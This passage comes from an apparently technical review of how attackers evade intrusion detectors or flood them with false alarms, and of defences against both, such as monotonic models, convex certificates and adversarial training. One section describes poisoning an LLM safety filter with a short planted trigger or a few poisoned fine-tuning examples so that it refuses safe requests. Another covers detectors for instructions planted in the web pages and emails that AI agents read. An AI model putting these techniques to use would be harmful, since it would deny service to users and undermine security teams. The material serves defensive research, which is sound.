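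Jia and colleagues then added a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps the best candidates from each round and recombines and mutates them. It left the sensor values unchanged and searched for the smallest change to the pump and valve settings that would pass every rule. The attacker did not know the rules but could see whether a sample passed. The repaired samples passed the rule checkers, and the detector's accuracy fell to 39.56%. Precision was 0.14 and recall 0.76, so most of the errors were again false alarms, which covered roughly 57% of all seconds, against 3% for missed attacks. The experiment shows that an attacker with pass-or-fail feedback can satisfy the rule checkers, but it does not show an intrusion hidden from both defences.

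Jia and colleagues assumed an attacker who sits between the sensors and the controllers. In a running plant, the controllers would act on the noisy values, but they tested the attack by altering recorded data, which could not show how the plant would react. They left open whether their attack could damage a plant.

### When the altered message has to do the harm

A car's control units exchange messages over a shared network, the CAN bus, which has no encryption or authentication. An intruder who controls one unit can silence another and send messages in its place. The intrusion detector reads the same messages as the brakes or the engine, so altering a message to look normal unavoidably changes what the car receives.

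Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, tested six detectors that examine message contents. Four predict the next message from the previous 39, using LSTMs or GRUs, a simpler type of recurrent network. The fifth, CANdito, is an autoencoder that reconstructs 40 messages at once, and the sixth is a small autoencoder that processes one message at a time. The data were two sets of real driving recordings, one with five kinds of artificial attack and the other with two kinds that researchers had carried out on a live vehicle.

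The attackers differed in what they knew. The white-box attacker had the detector itself. The grey-box attacker had only its training data, and the black-box attacker had only separate recordings, and both trained substitute models to attack. All of them used the gradient to lower the anomaly score of the malicious messages. These are the average detection rates over the seven kinds of attack and three evasion methods:

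| Detector | No evasion | White-box attacker | Black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-message autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| CANdito | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Short LSTM | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Long LSTM | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Short GRU | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Long GRU | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Detection by the four predictors fell by 21 to 24 percentage points against an attacker who knew them, and by about 7 against one who did not. For CANdito, the drops were about 5 and 3 points respectively. The strongest evasion method, DeepFool, cut detection by 31 points on average for the white-box attacker and by about 10 for the other two, so having the detector's training data helped very little without the detector itself. The black-box figures probably overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because the substitute models learned from other recordings in the same dataset, whereas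 a real attacker would have to record data from a similar car.

These detectors did not perform very well even before anyone tried to evade them. On the artificial attacks, the predictors' precision was mostly between 0.14 and 0.5, so in most tests more than half of their alarms were false. A stricter threshold would have reduced false alarms but made the detectors easier to evade.

Some of the reported effects are also doubtful. In one grey-box test, changes prepared on CANdito appeared to make an attack 10 to 17 points easier for the predictors to detect. Longari and colleagues suggest that a badly aimed change can make an attack more conspicuous. But these changes averaged about 1% of a signal's range or less, which seems far too small to have that effect. A mismatch between the baseline and the test samples is a more likely cause.

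The main question is whether the messages that escaped detection still did what the intruder wanted. Longari and colleagues compared the signals before and after the changes. In some plots the altered messages kept the shape of the attack and went undetected, but in others they ended up very close to what the silenced unit would have sent.

This happened repeatedly in the tests where the intruder gradually drives one signal, such as a speed, to a false value and replays old data for the rest. The gradient leads back towards the value that fits the rest of the message, which is roughly the true one, so according to the paper the result is almost the same as no attack. Yet these tests produced some of the largest measured successes. In one test, the long LSTM's detection rate fell from 0.63 to 0.12. Messages that no longer do harm do not count as evasion under the definition used here, so the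 loss in detection rate overstates what the intruder gained.

DeepFool's best results relied on large changes to the messages. Against random "fuzzing" messages, it cut the short LSTM's detection rate from 0.89 to 0.29, but the most-altered signal in each message moved by 79% of its full range on average. Changes that large hardly matter in random data, which has no intended effect to preserve, but they could stop a forged brake command from working as the attacker intended.

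Longari and colleagues show in example plots that an attack altered to evade detection can lose its effect, but they did not count how often this happened. The true rate of harmful evasion is therefore unknown, though it is at most the measured evasion rate and could be much lower. They also used recorded traffic rather than a test vehicle, so they did not observe how a car would respond to the altered messages.

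The bus is too fast for an attacker to compute changes as messages arrive, so they also tested sequences prepared in advance. The attacker waits until recent traffic matches the traffic a sequence was prepared for, then sends that sequence. For two of the 12 message types, whose signals vary slowly around a few common values, this worked 95% of the time when the preceding messages matched closely, and one sequence had nearly 1,800 possible starting points. For the other ten, suitable moments were rare. On average, a successful sequence needed more than 37 of the preceding messages to match, almost the detector's whole input.

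## False-alarm attacks: how they work and what has been measured

A false alarm does harm only through its consequences, whereas evasion succeeds as soon as the detector raises no alarm. The sensor (the machine that runs the detector) has to record each alarm and pass it on. Then an analyst judges it, or an automatic system responds by blocking an account, deleting a file or stopping a process. An attacker can use false alarms to overload the sensor, use up the analyst's attention or trigger a harmful automatic response.

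### Stick, Snot and the overloaded sensor

The best-known early tools, Stick and Snot, date from 2001. Both read the detection rules of Snort, an open-source network detector, and sent packets that matched them. Giovanni explains Stick's design in *Fun with Packets*. Snort's rules form a small language, so he wrote a compiler that reads a rule file and produces a program that sends random packets matching the rules. When new rules come out, the attacker only has to run the compiler again.

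The packets were easy to send because Snort, like most detectors of the time, examined each one on its own. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, requires two machines to exchange three short messages (a handshake) before they send any data. Snort did not check for the handshake, so one stray packet was enough to raise an alarm. The sender needed no reply and could put a different forged address on every packet, which made the flood hard to filter out.

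Giovanni reports that the sensor raised more than 450 alarms within two seconds, its processor ran at 100%, and the system was too overloaded to respond to the stop command. In a mailing-list post as Cortez (2001), Giovanni added that a commercial sensor, RealSecure 5.5, shut down with an error during testing. According to a press report that security curmudgeon (2001) reposted as *IDS Stress Test Utility called 'Stick'*, RealSecure's maker, ISS, soon had two fixes, and the attacker's bandwidth limits the effect.

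Tedesco and Aickelin (2013), in *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, ran a detector with about 1,600 Snort-style signatures on recorded traffic in which an attacker had sent 587,482 packets in 80 seconds. The detector raised 300,299 alerts and wrote 472 MB of data. At that rate, it would write about 21 GB in an hour.

The run took 81 seconds, slightly longer than the recorded traffic lasted, though the processor was busy for only 35 seconds. The sensor probably spent much of the remaining time writing alerts to disk, because the same run took 50 seconds when throttling limited the number of alerts recorded. The test machine was a 667 MHz laptop, so a modern sensor could handle far more traffic. The recording also contained a real attack, so the test measured the load from all alarms, not only false ones.

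An overloaded sensor can lose alerts or stop working. Network sensors often inspect a copy of the traffic, so the network keeps running when a sensor fails, and an intruder can pass unobserved.

Stick could trigger alerts without opening a TCP connection until Snort 1.8 began ignoring TCP data outside established connections. But some exploits fit in a single packet, and some protocols have no handshake, so certain signatures must still match isolated packets.

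### Squealing: a few well-chosen false alarms

A sudden flood of alarms is easy to notice. In *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) expected competent administrators to recognise Stick and worried more about covert false alarms. They called the technique "squealing", after Snort's pig logo. Their tool, which they did not release, could match almost every signature in the rule files of Snort 1.6.3 and so raise several hundred kinds of alarm.

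An attacker could use false alarms to hide a real attack, or forge packets so that one organisation seems to be attacking another. Enough false alarms would also make the detector's logs worthless as evidence. If the detector learns from traffic, the false data could distort its model of normal behaviour.

The remaining use, target conditioning, needs very few alarms. The attacker repeats some harmless activity that sets off a particular alarm. The administrator investigates, finds nothing wrong, and marks that alarm as a false positive to be filtered out in future. The attacker then uses the same activity to exploit a real weakness. The activity still matches the detector's signature, but the administrator no longer sees the alarm.

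Patton and colleagues showed that they could raise the alarms, but they did not test whether administrators would respond as the five uses require, and they did not test an anomaly detector. Bolzoni and Etalle suggest in *APHRODITE* that an anomaly detector would be at least as easy to set off, because any input very different from the training data, such as a long run of one repeated character, would set it off. They did not test this either. MITRE calls the technique chaff data and still grades it as "Feasible" rather than "Realized".

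### Using up the analysts' attention

In the base-rate example, the detector raises 1,018 alarms a day, 18 of them real. Suppose the analysts can read 1,000 a day, choose them at random and judge each one correctly. They will see an average of 17.7 of the 18 real alarms. An attacker now adds 9,000 false alarms that look just like the others. Each alarm then has about a 10% chance of being read, so the analysts see an average of only 1.8 of the 18 real alarms. The detector still catches 90% of intrusion events, but the analysts learn of only 9%.

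This overstates the attacker's success if an intrusion sets off several alarms, because reading one of them may be enough. If each alarm has a chance $q$ of being read and an intrusion causes $k$ alarms, the chance that staff read at least one is

$$1 - (1-q)^k.$$

Each intrusion in the example touches ten records, of which the detector flags nine on average. The last column shows how long Stick would take at 225 alarms a second:

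| False alarms added | Chance that staff read a given alarm | Real alarms read, of 18 | Chance of reading at least one of an intrusion's nine alarms | Time needed at Stick's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 17.7 | almost 100% | none |
| 9,000 | 10% | 1.8 | 61% | 40 seconds |
| 99,000 | 1% | 0.18 | 9% | about 7 minutes |

With 9,000 false alarms, analysts miss most of the real alarms but still have a better than even chance of finding each intrusion. To be fairly safe, an attacker needs about ten times as many, which takes little effort if the sensor can record them all.

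The figures depend heavily on the assumption that nobody can tell the false alarms from the real ones. If a simple rule removes half of the 9,000 false alarms, the analysts read 3.3 real alarms instead of 1.8.

Analysts who read alarms in order of arrival miss none, but a single burst of 9,000 puts them nine days behind. They never catch up, because the ordinary load of 1,018 a day already exceeds what they can read. Giovanni designed Stick to exploit the fact that organisations hire just enough people for the normal number of alarms.

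*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* defines the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. In the example, the flood raises this rate from about 2% to 90%. The survey also describes how overworked analysts cope, such as by suppressing whole categories of alert or skimming by severity. Either habit would help an attacker who knows about it.

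The arithmetic treats the analysts' capacity as fixed, but pressure can change how well people work. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models an operator who faces both feints and real attacks, and accounts for the operator's stress, expertise and efficiency. Huang and Zhu call this combination of feints and real attacks an informational denial-of-service attack. In their example, an attacker repeatedly tries to log in to a database with wrong passwords while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The login alarms distract the operator from the sensor alarms. The model also includes the cost of an attack, and in some cases the most destructive attacks cost the attacker too much to be worthwhile.

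The results come from simulated attacks and simulated operators. They support the idea that feints can work, but they do not show how many feints a real control room could handle.

### How many alarms staff already receive

A flood of false alarms does the most harm where staff have no time to spare, and many teams seem to have none. Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) say in *Cutting the Fuse* that a typical company's security operations centre may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, or about 2,400 a day. In their experience, a team of ten can properly process about 300 a day. If both figures described the same centre, its staff could not properly process almost 90% of the alerts, even without a flood.

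Huang and Zhu cite a Ponemon Institute report, which found that organisations spend nearly 21,000 hours a year analysing false alarms, roughly the working time of ten people, at an average cost of $1.27 million. Bolzoni and Etalle cite older monitoring that collected more than 15,000 alerts per sensor per day.

Estimates of the share of alarms that are false vary widely. Wu and colleagues give over 51%, and 60–80% for other studies. Bolzoni and Etalle cite up to 99%. The survey of alert screening reports that in one large operations centre only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

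These figures probably measure different things. An alert about a failed scan from the internet can be accurate but unrelated to any successful attack, so some organisations may count it as a true positive and others as noise. Most of the figures are also second-hand. Wu and colleagues base the 300-a-day capacity on their own experience and give no data for it, and the 0.01% comes from a single centre.

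The 1.8% precision in the base-rate example lies well within the range. At 0.01% precision, a team that read 1,000 alarms a day would find a real one every ten days. If an attack raised the number of alarms tenfold and the team still read 1,000 a day, it would find a real one every hundred days.

### Making the automatic response do the damage

Giovanni wrote that organisations rarely automated their responses to network alarms because they were afraid of denying service to themselves. Antivirus programs are an exception, and several of them automatically quarantine suspicious files by default.

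Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, studied four commercial scanners and the open-source ClamAV. To recover the scanners' signatures, they changed parts of 9,969 known malware files and rescanned them. If a change stopped the alarm, the altered bytes belonged to the signature. About 38% of the recovered signatures were simple byte patterns. They then planted these patterns in harmless Windows programs such as Calculator and Paint. The scanners flagged 68% of the modified programs, with rates ranging from 23% to 95% across products.

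An attacker who can already write to the victim's files has little use for this trick. Wressnegger and colleagues therefore looked for places where a program saves text that a stranger has sent:

- **Login records.** Linux writes the usernames from failed logins to a log file. Someone guessing passwords can try a username that contains a virus signature, and ClamAV, if configured to do so, will remove the log that records the guessing.
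- **Email.** The Thunderbird mail program keeps messages together in one file. A single message containing a signature can make the scanner delete or quarantine the whole inbox.
- **Browser cookies.** Chrome stores the names of cookies unencrypted. A website can set a cookie whose name is a signature, after which the scanner blocks the cookie database and the user has to log in again to some sites.

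Only about 5% of the signatures fully overlapped with another vendor's, so a different scanner at the mail gateway would probably let the message through. The login case is especially useful to an intruder because the false alarm destroys evidence of a real attack.

### Harmless files altered to look like malware

A machine-learning detector has no signature to copy, so the attacker has to search for changes that raise its score. Tools that disguise malware already search for changes that lower the score. Kozák and Jureček (2025) reversed seven of these tools in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*. The reversed tools stop when the detector classifies the file as malware. Tools that use the gradient now move in the opposite direction along it. Tools that inserted pieces of harmless programs now insert pieces of malware.

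The harmless files came from a clean installation of Windows 10. One target detector, GBDT, uses decision trees on measured properties of a file. The other, MalConv, is a neural network that reads the file's raw bytes. The table shows how often each tool succeeded in either direction:

| Tool and what it changes | Target | Harmless files classified as malware | Malware classified as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
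| AMG, random edits | GBDT | 30% | 36% |
| MAB-Malware, edits chosen by trial and error | GBDT | 84% | 75% |
| MAB-Malware, edits chosen by trial and error | MalConv | 65% | 91% |
| FGSM, bytes in unused space | MalConv | 31% | 42% |
| GAMMA, inserted content from the other class | MalConv | 16% | 36% |
| Partial DOS, part of an obsolete header | MalConv | 72% | 93% |
| Full DOS, the header and its small program | MalConv | 98% | 56% |
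| Extended DOS, the same and the space after it | MalConv | 97% | 44% |

Neither direction is consistently easier. With all files pooled, the attacks succeed on 54% of harmless files and 57% of malware. The DOS tools alter a part of the file that remains only for compatibility with old operating systems, so MalConv must be relying on bytes that have little to do with what a program does.

The false-alarm attacker may be stronger than these results suggest, because the reversed tools still allowed only edits that preserve a program's function, and a program does not need to work to trigger a false alarm.

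Kozák and Jureček also added the altered files to GBDT's training data. With 30,000 training files and 10% contamination, the detector caught 83.9% of malware at a 1% false positive rate when the added files were harmless and 86.1% when they were malware, so the harmless files did slightly more damage. A smaller test with 2,000 training files is inconclusive because the detector caught only 62.4% of malware before poisoning, and some of the poisoned versions did better.

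These experiments do not measure the harm caused by false alarms. An alarm on an altered copy of Calculator does not affect anyone's genuine Calculator, so to cause harm the attacker must either deliver the copy to victims or get the detector to generalise from the copy to the original. Kozák and Jureček expect users to lose trust and software makers to have their products blocked, but they did not test commercial scanners or users.

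### When a crafted file affects the genuine one

Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, report that Microsoft suffered this kind of generalisation in 2013. On 6 March, somebody fed its automated systems hundreds of crafted clean files. The next day, its antivirus software wrongly identified a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility as malware. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected them within eight hours.

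*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) describes a false-alarm attack on antivirus software. The attacker inserted fragments of antivirus signatures into clean files, in the section where a program keeps resources such as icons. The attacker then used the anonymity network Tor to submit about 300 of these files to VirusTotal, a service that shares suspicious files among security companies. Microsoft's automation treated them as disguised malware and generated a signature that also covered the clean code, so it matched the genuine programs. A partner that had copied the signature raised false alarms too.

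About 2,000 junk files followed from late April. They seemed intended to produce signatures that would match other files by coincidence. One nearly caused another false detection, and two turned up in the August test collection of AV-Test, an antivirus testing organisation.

This is much better evidence than a laboratory test that false alarms can do large-scale harm. The attacker's motive is less clear. Batchelder and Jia assumed that the attacker was looking for weaknesses in the automation, and nobody identified who was responsible.

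The antivirus industry had already seen such errors spread. *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, a 2015 Reuters story published by iTnews, describes an experiment that Kaspersky Lab made public in 2010. The company created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that they were malicious. Within a week and a half, up to 14 companies had declared the files dangerous.

The story's main claim is far more serious and remains disputed. Two anonymous former employees said that Kaspersky had, for more than ten years, secretly tricked rivals' products into flagging good files. Kaspersky denied it, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the Microsoft incident. Kaspersky Lab (2015) said that files from an unknown source had caused false detections in its own products in 2012. Krebs on Security (2015) reported that the head of Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, said both firms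 had experimented with ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted their rivals' detections.

### Blocking users through an AI safety filter

Chatbots are a newer target. A safety filter classifies each request as safe or unsafe, and the system automatically refuses those labelled unsafe. Most research concerns jailbreaks, which get harmful requests past the filter. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied how to make a filter reject safe requests.

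The attacker plants a short piece of text in the template that a user's software adds to every request. To find this text, the attacker starts with an openly harmful prompt that the filter reliably rejects. An algorithm then replaces or deletes pieces of it, keeping versions that still cause rejections but are shorter and less obviously harmful. The result can look like a few meaningless words. When the attacker had full knowledge of Llama Guard 3, a filter whose parameters are public, about 30 characters were enough to block over 97% of users' requests.

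They also made a version of ChatGPT refuse 78% of requests with twenty poisoned training examples, each pairing a safe request with a refusal.

The first attack requires access to the victim's template, for example through a software flaw or by persuading the user to install a malicious one. An attacker with that access could often break the software instead, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the inserted text is harder to notice than a program that shuts down. The attack on training requires access to the fine-tuning data, which limits it mostly to insiders and suppliers.

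### Why there is less evidence than on evasion

None of the work on false alarms measured whether a flood of them made real analysts miss a real intrusion. For sequence models, the closest work is Jia and colleagues' noise experiment, but no operator had to respond to its false alarms. Zizzo and colleagues, by contrast, could report whether false data had hidden each physical attack on a water plant from an LSTM.

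Researchers give several reasons for the imbalance, some of which concern what attackers want. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, acknowledge that false positives can deny service but concentrate on evasion because a fraudster wants the fraud to go through. Barreno and colleagues suspected that attackers had easier ways to deny service. The argument is reasonable for a thief working alone, but it doesn't cover a competitor, a saboteur or an intruder who needs a distraction.

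Kozák and Jureček found that research on altered files had concentrated on malware, and Zhang and colleagues describe a similar focus on jailbreaks. These observations don't show whether real attackers have the same preference.

Victims may also fail to recognise a false-alarm attack. Security executives told Reuters that the damage is hard to assess because antivirus programs produce false positives for many reasons, and companies catch many incidents after only a few customers have noticed them. In 2001, Patton and colleagues could not say whether anyone was already using their technique. After the printer incident, Batchelder told staff not to look for the culprit because fixing the weakness mattered more.

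## Defences that stop evasion but not false alarms

Many defences assume that an attacker only wants harmful activity to pass as harmless. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, reason that the author of a harmless program has no wish to see it flagged as malware. That is true of the author, but a competitor or saboteur might want it flagged. Ignoring such attackers makes a detector much easier to design, because it only has to keep raising its true alarms, but nothing then limits how many false alarms an attacker can cause.

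### Models whose score can only rise

An attacker can easily evade a malware detector by padding, which means leaving the malicious code unchanged and adding harmless-looking content until it outweighs the evidence of harm. A monotonic model prevents this because adding content never lowers its malware score.

The simplest version in Fleshman and colleagues' paper scores a file on yes-or-no features, where $x_i$ is 1 if the file contains a particular byte sequence and 0 if not. The detector raises an alarm when

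$$w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n \ge |b|, \qquad \text{with every } w_i \ge 0.$$

Training would otherwise give negative weights to sequences typical of harmless files, but under the constraint those weights end up at zero. These sequences still help to set the threshold $|b|$ during training, but they do not affect the score of a new file.

Fleshman and colleagues applied the same constraint to every layer of MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes. They then appended an unused section to 1,000 malicious files and filled it with bytes chosen to lower the score. This hid 95.4% of the files from the ordinary network but only 0.6% from the constrained one. Adding the 41 most harmless-looking sequences hid every file from the ordinary byte-sequence detector and none from the constrained version.

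The guarantee failed for the remaining 0.6% because of how MalConv handles short files. It pads them to a fixed length with a special value, which it had learned to treat as slightly malicious, probably because malware files were shorter on average. The appended section replaced some of this padding, which in effect removed a suspicious feature. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that later studies also evaded non-negative MalConv by appending content. The paper's own model, which analyses a graph of a program's functions, resisted injected code only when both of its parts had non-negative weights.

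*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that one can rewrite every classifier with this kind of robustness as a monotonic one by changing its features. The detector's verdict can serve as the only feature, because if no change available to the attacker can switch an alarm off, no such change can lower the verdict.

Additions also raise the score of a harmless file. Suppose each suspicious feature adds 1 to the score, the threshold is 4, and an ordinary program's familiar features contribute −4 in total to an unconstrained model's score but 0 to a monotonic model's. An attacker trying to cause a false alarm must add eight suspicious features to trigger the unconstrained model but only four to trigger the monotonic one. The actual difference would vary because training with the constraint also changes the other weights and the threshold. With the monotonic model, the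 program's owner also cannot cancel the alarm by adding benign-looking content.

In their malware and spam experiments, Fleshman and colleagues tested only evasion. The closest evidence on false alarms comes from antivirus scanners that search for simple byte patterns. These scanners are monotonic, since a match raises an alarm whatever else the file contains. Wressnegger and colleagues triggered false alarms by planting such patterns in harmless programs.

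The constraint also has a cost when nobody is attacking. The false positive rates below are approximate, calculated from the published precision and recall and the mix of classes in the data:

| Detector | Harmful items missed, ordinary | Harmful items missed, monotonic | False positive rate, ordinary | False positive rate, monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 2.8% | 11.2% | 9% | 9% |
| Byte sequences | 1.3% | 11.5% | 8% | 8% |
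| Spam filter, 2006 mail | 0.7% | 18.0% | 5% | 15% |
| Spam filter, 2007 mail | 0.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 7% |

For malware, nearly all the extra errors from the constraint were missed malicious files. For spam, the constraint also caused many more false alarms, presumably because ordinary words can no longer offset a few spam-like words in a legitimate message.

*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar drop in detection on more than a million programs. Its monotonic classifier caught 62% of malware at a 1% false positive rate, about 13% less than an unrestricted one. Microsoft recommends the approach because an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade it, which is harder than adding clean ones.

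Most detectors of this type know only the features in a fixed list from their training data. The latest design, *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), uses a text encoder that turns any feature name, including a new one, into a list of numbers. The model keeps the largest value in each position across all the features of a file. Adding a feature can raise these maxima but never lower them, so it cannot lower the score, even if the attacker knows the whole model. But one planted feature with extreme values may be enough to set the maxima for an entire harmless file. An attacker seeking false alarms might also be able to invent a feature name that the encoder places close to malicious ones.

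Monotonic models also suit logs, to which an attacker can often only add. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, each new line in a program's log can only increase the probability that the program is malicious, so an intruder cannot dilute the evidence by doing ordinary work. But unlike a CUSUM, this score does not fall during quiet periods, so a false-alarm attacker could raise it by spreading a few odd but harmless actions over weeks. A program that runs for months might eventually set off an alarm even without an attacker.

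### Certificates that cover alarms only

Sensor readings are harder to protect this way because an attacker can move them up or down. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, guard against sufficiently small changes in any direction. Their networks are convex functions of their input, or of a simple transformation of it. A convex function is shaped like a bowl and never drops below any of its tangent planes.

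Let the detector raise an alarm when $f(x) > 0$, and let $\delta$ be the attacker's change. Because $f$ lies above its tangent plane at $x$,

$$f(x+\delta) \;\ge\; f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta \;\ge\; f(x) - \|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,\|\delta\|.$$

The second step uses the dual norm $\|\cdot\|_*$, which gives the most that a change of a given size can lower the tangent plane. If $\|\delta\|$ is the largest change to any single input value, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The right-hand side stays positive, and so does the score, as long as

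$$\|\delta\| < \frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_*}.$$

No change smaller than this bound can remove the alarm. If the network first transforms the input, the bound is divided by the largest factor by which the transformation can stretch the distance between two inputs.

The running sum in the usual anomaly detector is convex in the residuals if we ignore its reset, because it consists of absolute values, sums and a maximum with zero. Suppose the allowance is $\kappa = 0.5$, the threshold is $\tau = 5$, and ten residuals of 1.5 have brought the sum to 10. Then $f(x) = 10 - 5 = 5$. The gradient with respect to each residual is 1, so the gradient's dual norm is 10 and the bound is $5/10 = 0.5$. The bound is exact here, because lowering every residual by 0.5 brings the sum to 5, which just avoids an alarm. The bound covers changes to the residuals but not to the sensor readings, because the readings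 pass through an LSTM, which is not convex.

Convexity gives no similar protection to harmless inputs, because the tangent plane gives a lower limit on the score and ruling out a false alarm requires an upper limit. A convex score can rise arbitrarily steeply. For example, $f(x) = kx^2 - 1$ has a score of −1 and a flat tangent at the harmless input $x = 0$ for every value of $k$. But the smallest change that sets off an alarm is just over 1 if $k = 1$, and just over 0.01 if $k = 10{,}000$.

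Pfrommer and colleagues accept this because they expect a spammer to push a message towards "not spam" and "never conversely", and they apply the same reasoning to malware and malicious network traffic. The poisoning attack on SpamBayes is a counterexample, because it made the filter reject ordinary mail.

The designer could swap the classes by training a convex function $g$ and raising an alarm only when $g(x) \le 0$. The same derivation then proves that no small change can turn a harmless input with $g(x) > 0$ into a false alarm, but the detector loses its guarantee against evasion. Without a transformation, the swap also makes the set of inputs that raise alarms convex, whereas in the original design the set that raises no alarm is convex. Any average of two inputs that raise alarms must then raise one too. If water levels of 200 mm and 1,200 mm both raise alarms, so must their average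 of 700 mm, although it may be normal. A transformation that includes each reading's distance from its usual value, as one of Pfrommer and colleagues' does, can avoid this.

Computing a certificate for an image made from a malware file's bytes took about 3 milliseconds, compared with nearly two minutes for a standard method that classifies many noisy copies of the file. Each certificate gives a number of bytes that an attacker could change arbitrarily without escaping detection. Pfrommer and colleagues warn that this is mainly illustrative, because reordering unrelated instructions can change far more bytes than that. The test involved recognising one family of malware in a malware collection, so it provides no evidence about false alarms on harmless files.

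These tests compared methods at the threshold where accuracy on the two classes was equal, but intrusions are so rare that an operator would need a much stricter threshold. Raising the threshold by $c$ lowers $f(x)$ by $c$, which shrinks every bound by $c/\|\nabla f(x)\|_*$. The certified protection would therefore be smaller in practice.

### Training on disguised attacks only

Adversarial training adds disguised examples with their correct labels to the training data. In security, these examples are usually attacks, so the detector learns to treat inputs close to a known attack as attacks too. Some harmless inputs also lie close to attacks, and the detector can flag them by mistake. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that earlier attempts had drastically increased the false positive rate.

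In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras disguised 250,000 malicious connections in many ways, added the results to the training data and retrained three networks. They report more false positives and fewer false negatives after retraining. For the C-LSTM, which combines convolutional layers with an LSTM, precision on ordinary test data fell from 0.967 to 0.953 while recall rose from 0.952 to 0.955. About 16% of the connections were malicious, which implies that the false positive rate rose from roughly 0.6% to 0.9%. On a test set of 3.4 million connections, that is about 8,000 more false alarms and 1,600 more detections.

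The new C-LSTM raised more false alarms than the old one, but it detected about half of the disguised connections that the old one had missed. The simplest of the three networks gained similar resistance with no measurable rise in false alarms, so the two do not always go together.

Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues (*Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells*, 2024) studied commands that make a compromised machine connect to the attacker and hand over control. These commands are hard to tell from administrators' work because they use ordinary Linux tools. The researchers collected harmless commands from a company with about 50,000 Linux machines and generated malicious ones from templates. Their best detector, which uses decision trees, caught 99.94% of the malicious commands at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

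They then disguised the malicious commands in two ways. Putting ordinary commands in front of them had little effect on the decision trees but fooled the neural networks. Rewriting parts of the malicious commands, for example by giving the network address as a single decimal number, cut the detection rate of the decision trees and one of the neural networks to zero. With both disguises at full strength, the best of the four detectors caught 39% of the malicious commands. After adversarial training, the disguises had little effect on any of the detectors.

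Trizna and colleagues also report that training on both disguises together did not harm performance on the original test set. But they compare the models by accuracy, which is a poor measure of false alarms at such low rates. Half the test commands are malicious, so if the false positive rate rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, accuracy would fall by only about 0.05 percentage points. The company's machines produce about 12 million events a day. If the detector scored each one, the same change would raise false alarms from 120 a day to 12,000. Even the original rate is uncertain, because 1 in 100,000 amounts to about two false alarms among the 235,000 harmless test commands.

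The training also changed what the decision trees relied on. In the ordinary version, the strongest sign of an attack was the dot in a network address. In the hardened version, the strongest influence was a word typical of the company's own harmless commands, with about four times the weight of the strongest harmless sign in the ordinary version. Legitimate commands that lack such words might therefore look more suspicious. An attacker seeking false alarms could also run a harmless command that prints the text of a malicious one. A model trained to find malicious commands among ordinary text would probably flag it.

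A 2026 example shows how high the cost can be. AI agents that read web pages and emails can come across instructions planted by an attacker, for instance to send money. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a detector that removes suspicious sentences before the agent reads them. To harden it, they had a language model paraphrase the malicious sentences, and they varied the weight of these paraphrases in training. The table covers two sets of tasks, AgentDojo and the harder AgentDyn:

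| Weight of disguised examples | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.005 | 57.1% | 6.6% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

When no attack is present, every sentence the detector removes is a false alarm, so the fall in completed tasks measures the damage from false alarms, though not the false positive rate. At the highest weight shown, the agent completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. A small weight worked much better on AgentDojo, where 0.005 slightly reduced successful attacks with almost no drop in completed tasks. Liu and colleagues recommend tuning the weight for each use because the trade-off varied widely between types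 of task. All these figures come from runs in which nobody was trying to cause false alarms.

### Deciding which errors to guard against

The designer can make this choice explicit. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) extend a method that trains a classifier to withstand every small change to its input. They add a matrix that rates the harm of each error an attacker might cause. On image-recognition tasks, this greatly reduced the errors marked as harmful while preserving overall accuracy.

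A detector has only two such errors, so the idea comes down to an objective like

$$\text{ordinary loss} \;+\; c_{\text{miss}} \times \text{worst-case loss on harmful inputs} \;+\; c_{\text{false}} \times \text{worst-case loss on harmless inputs},$$

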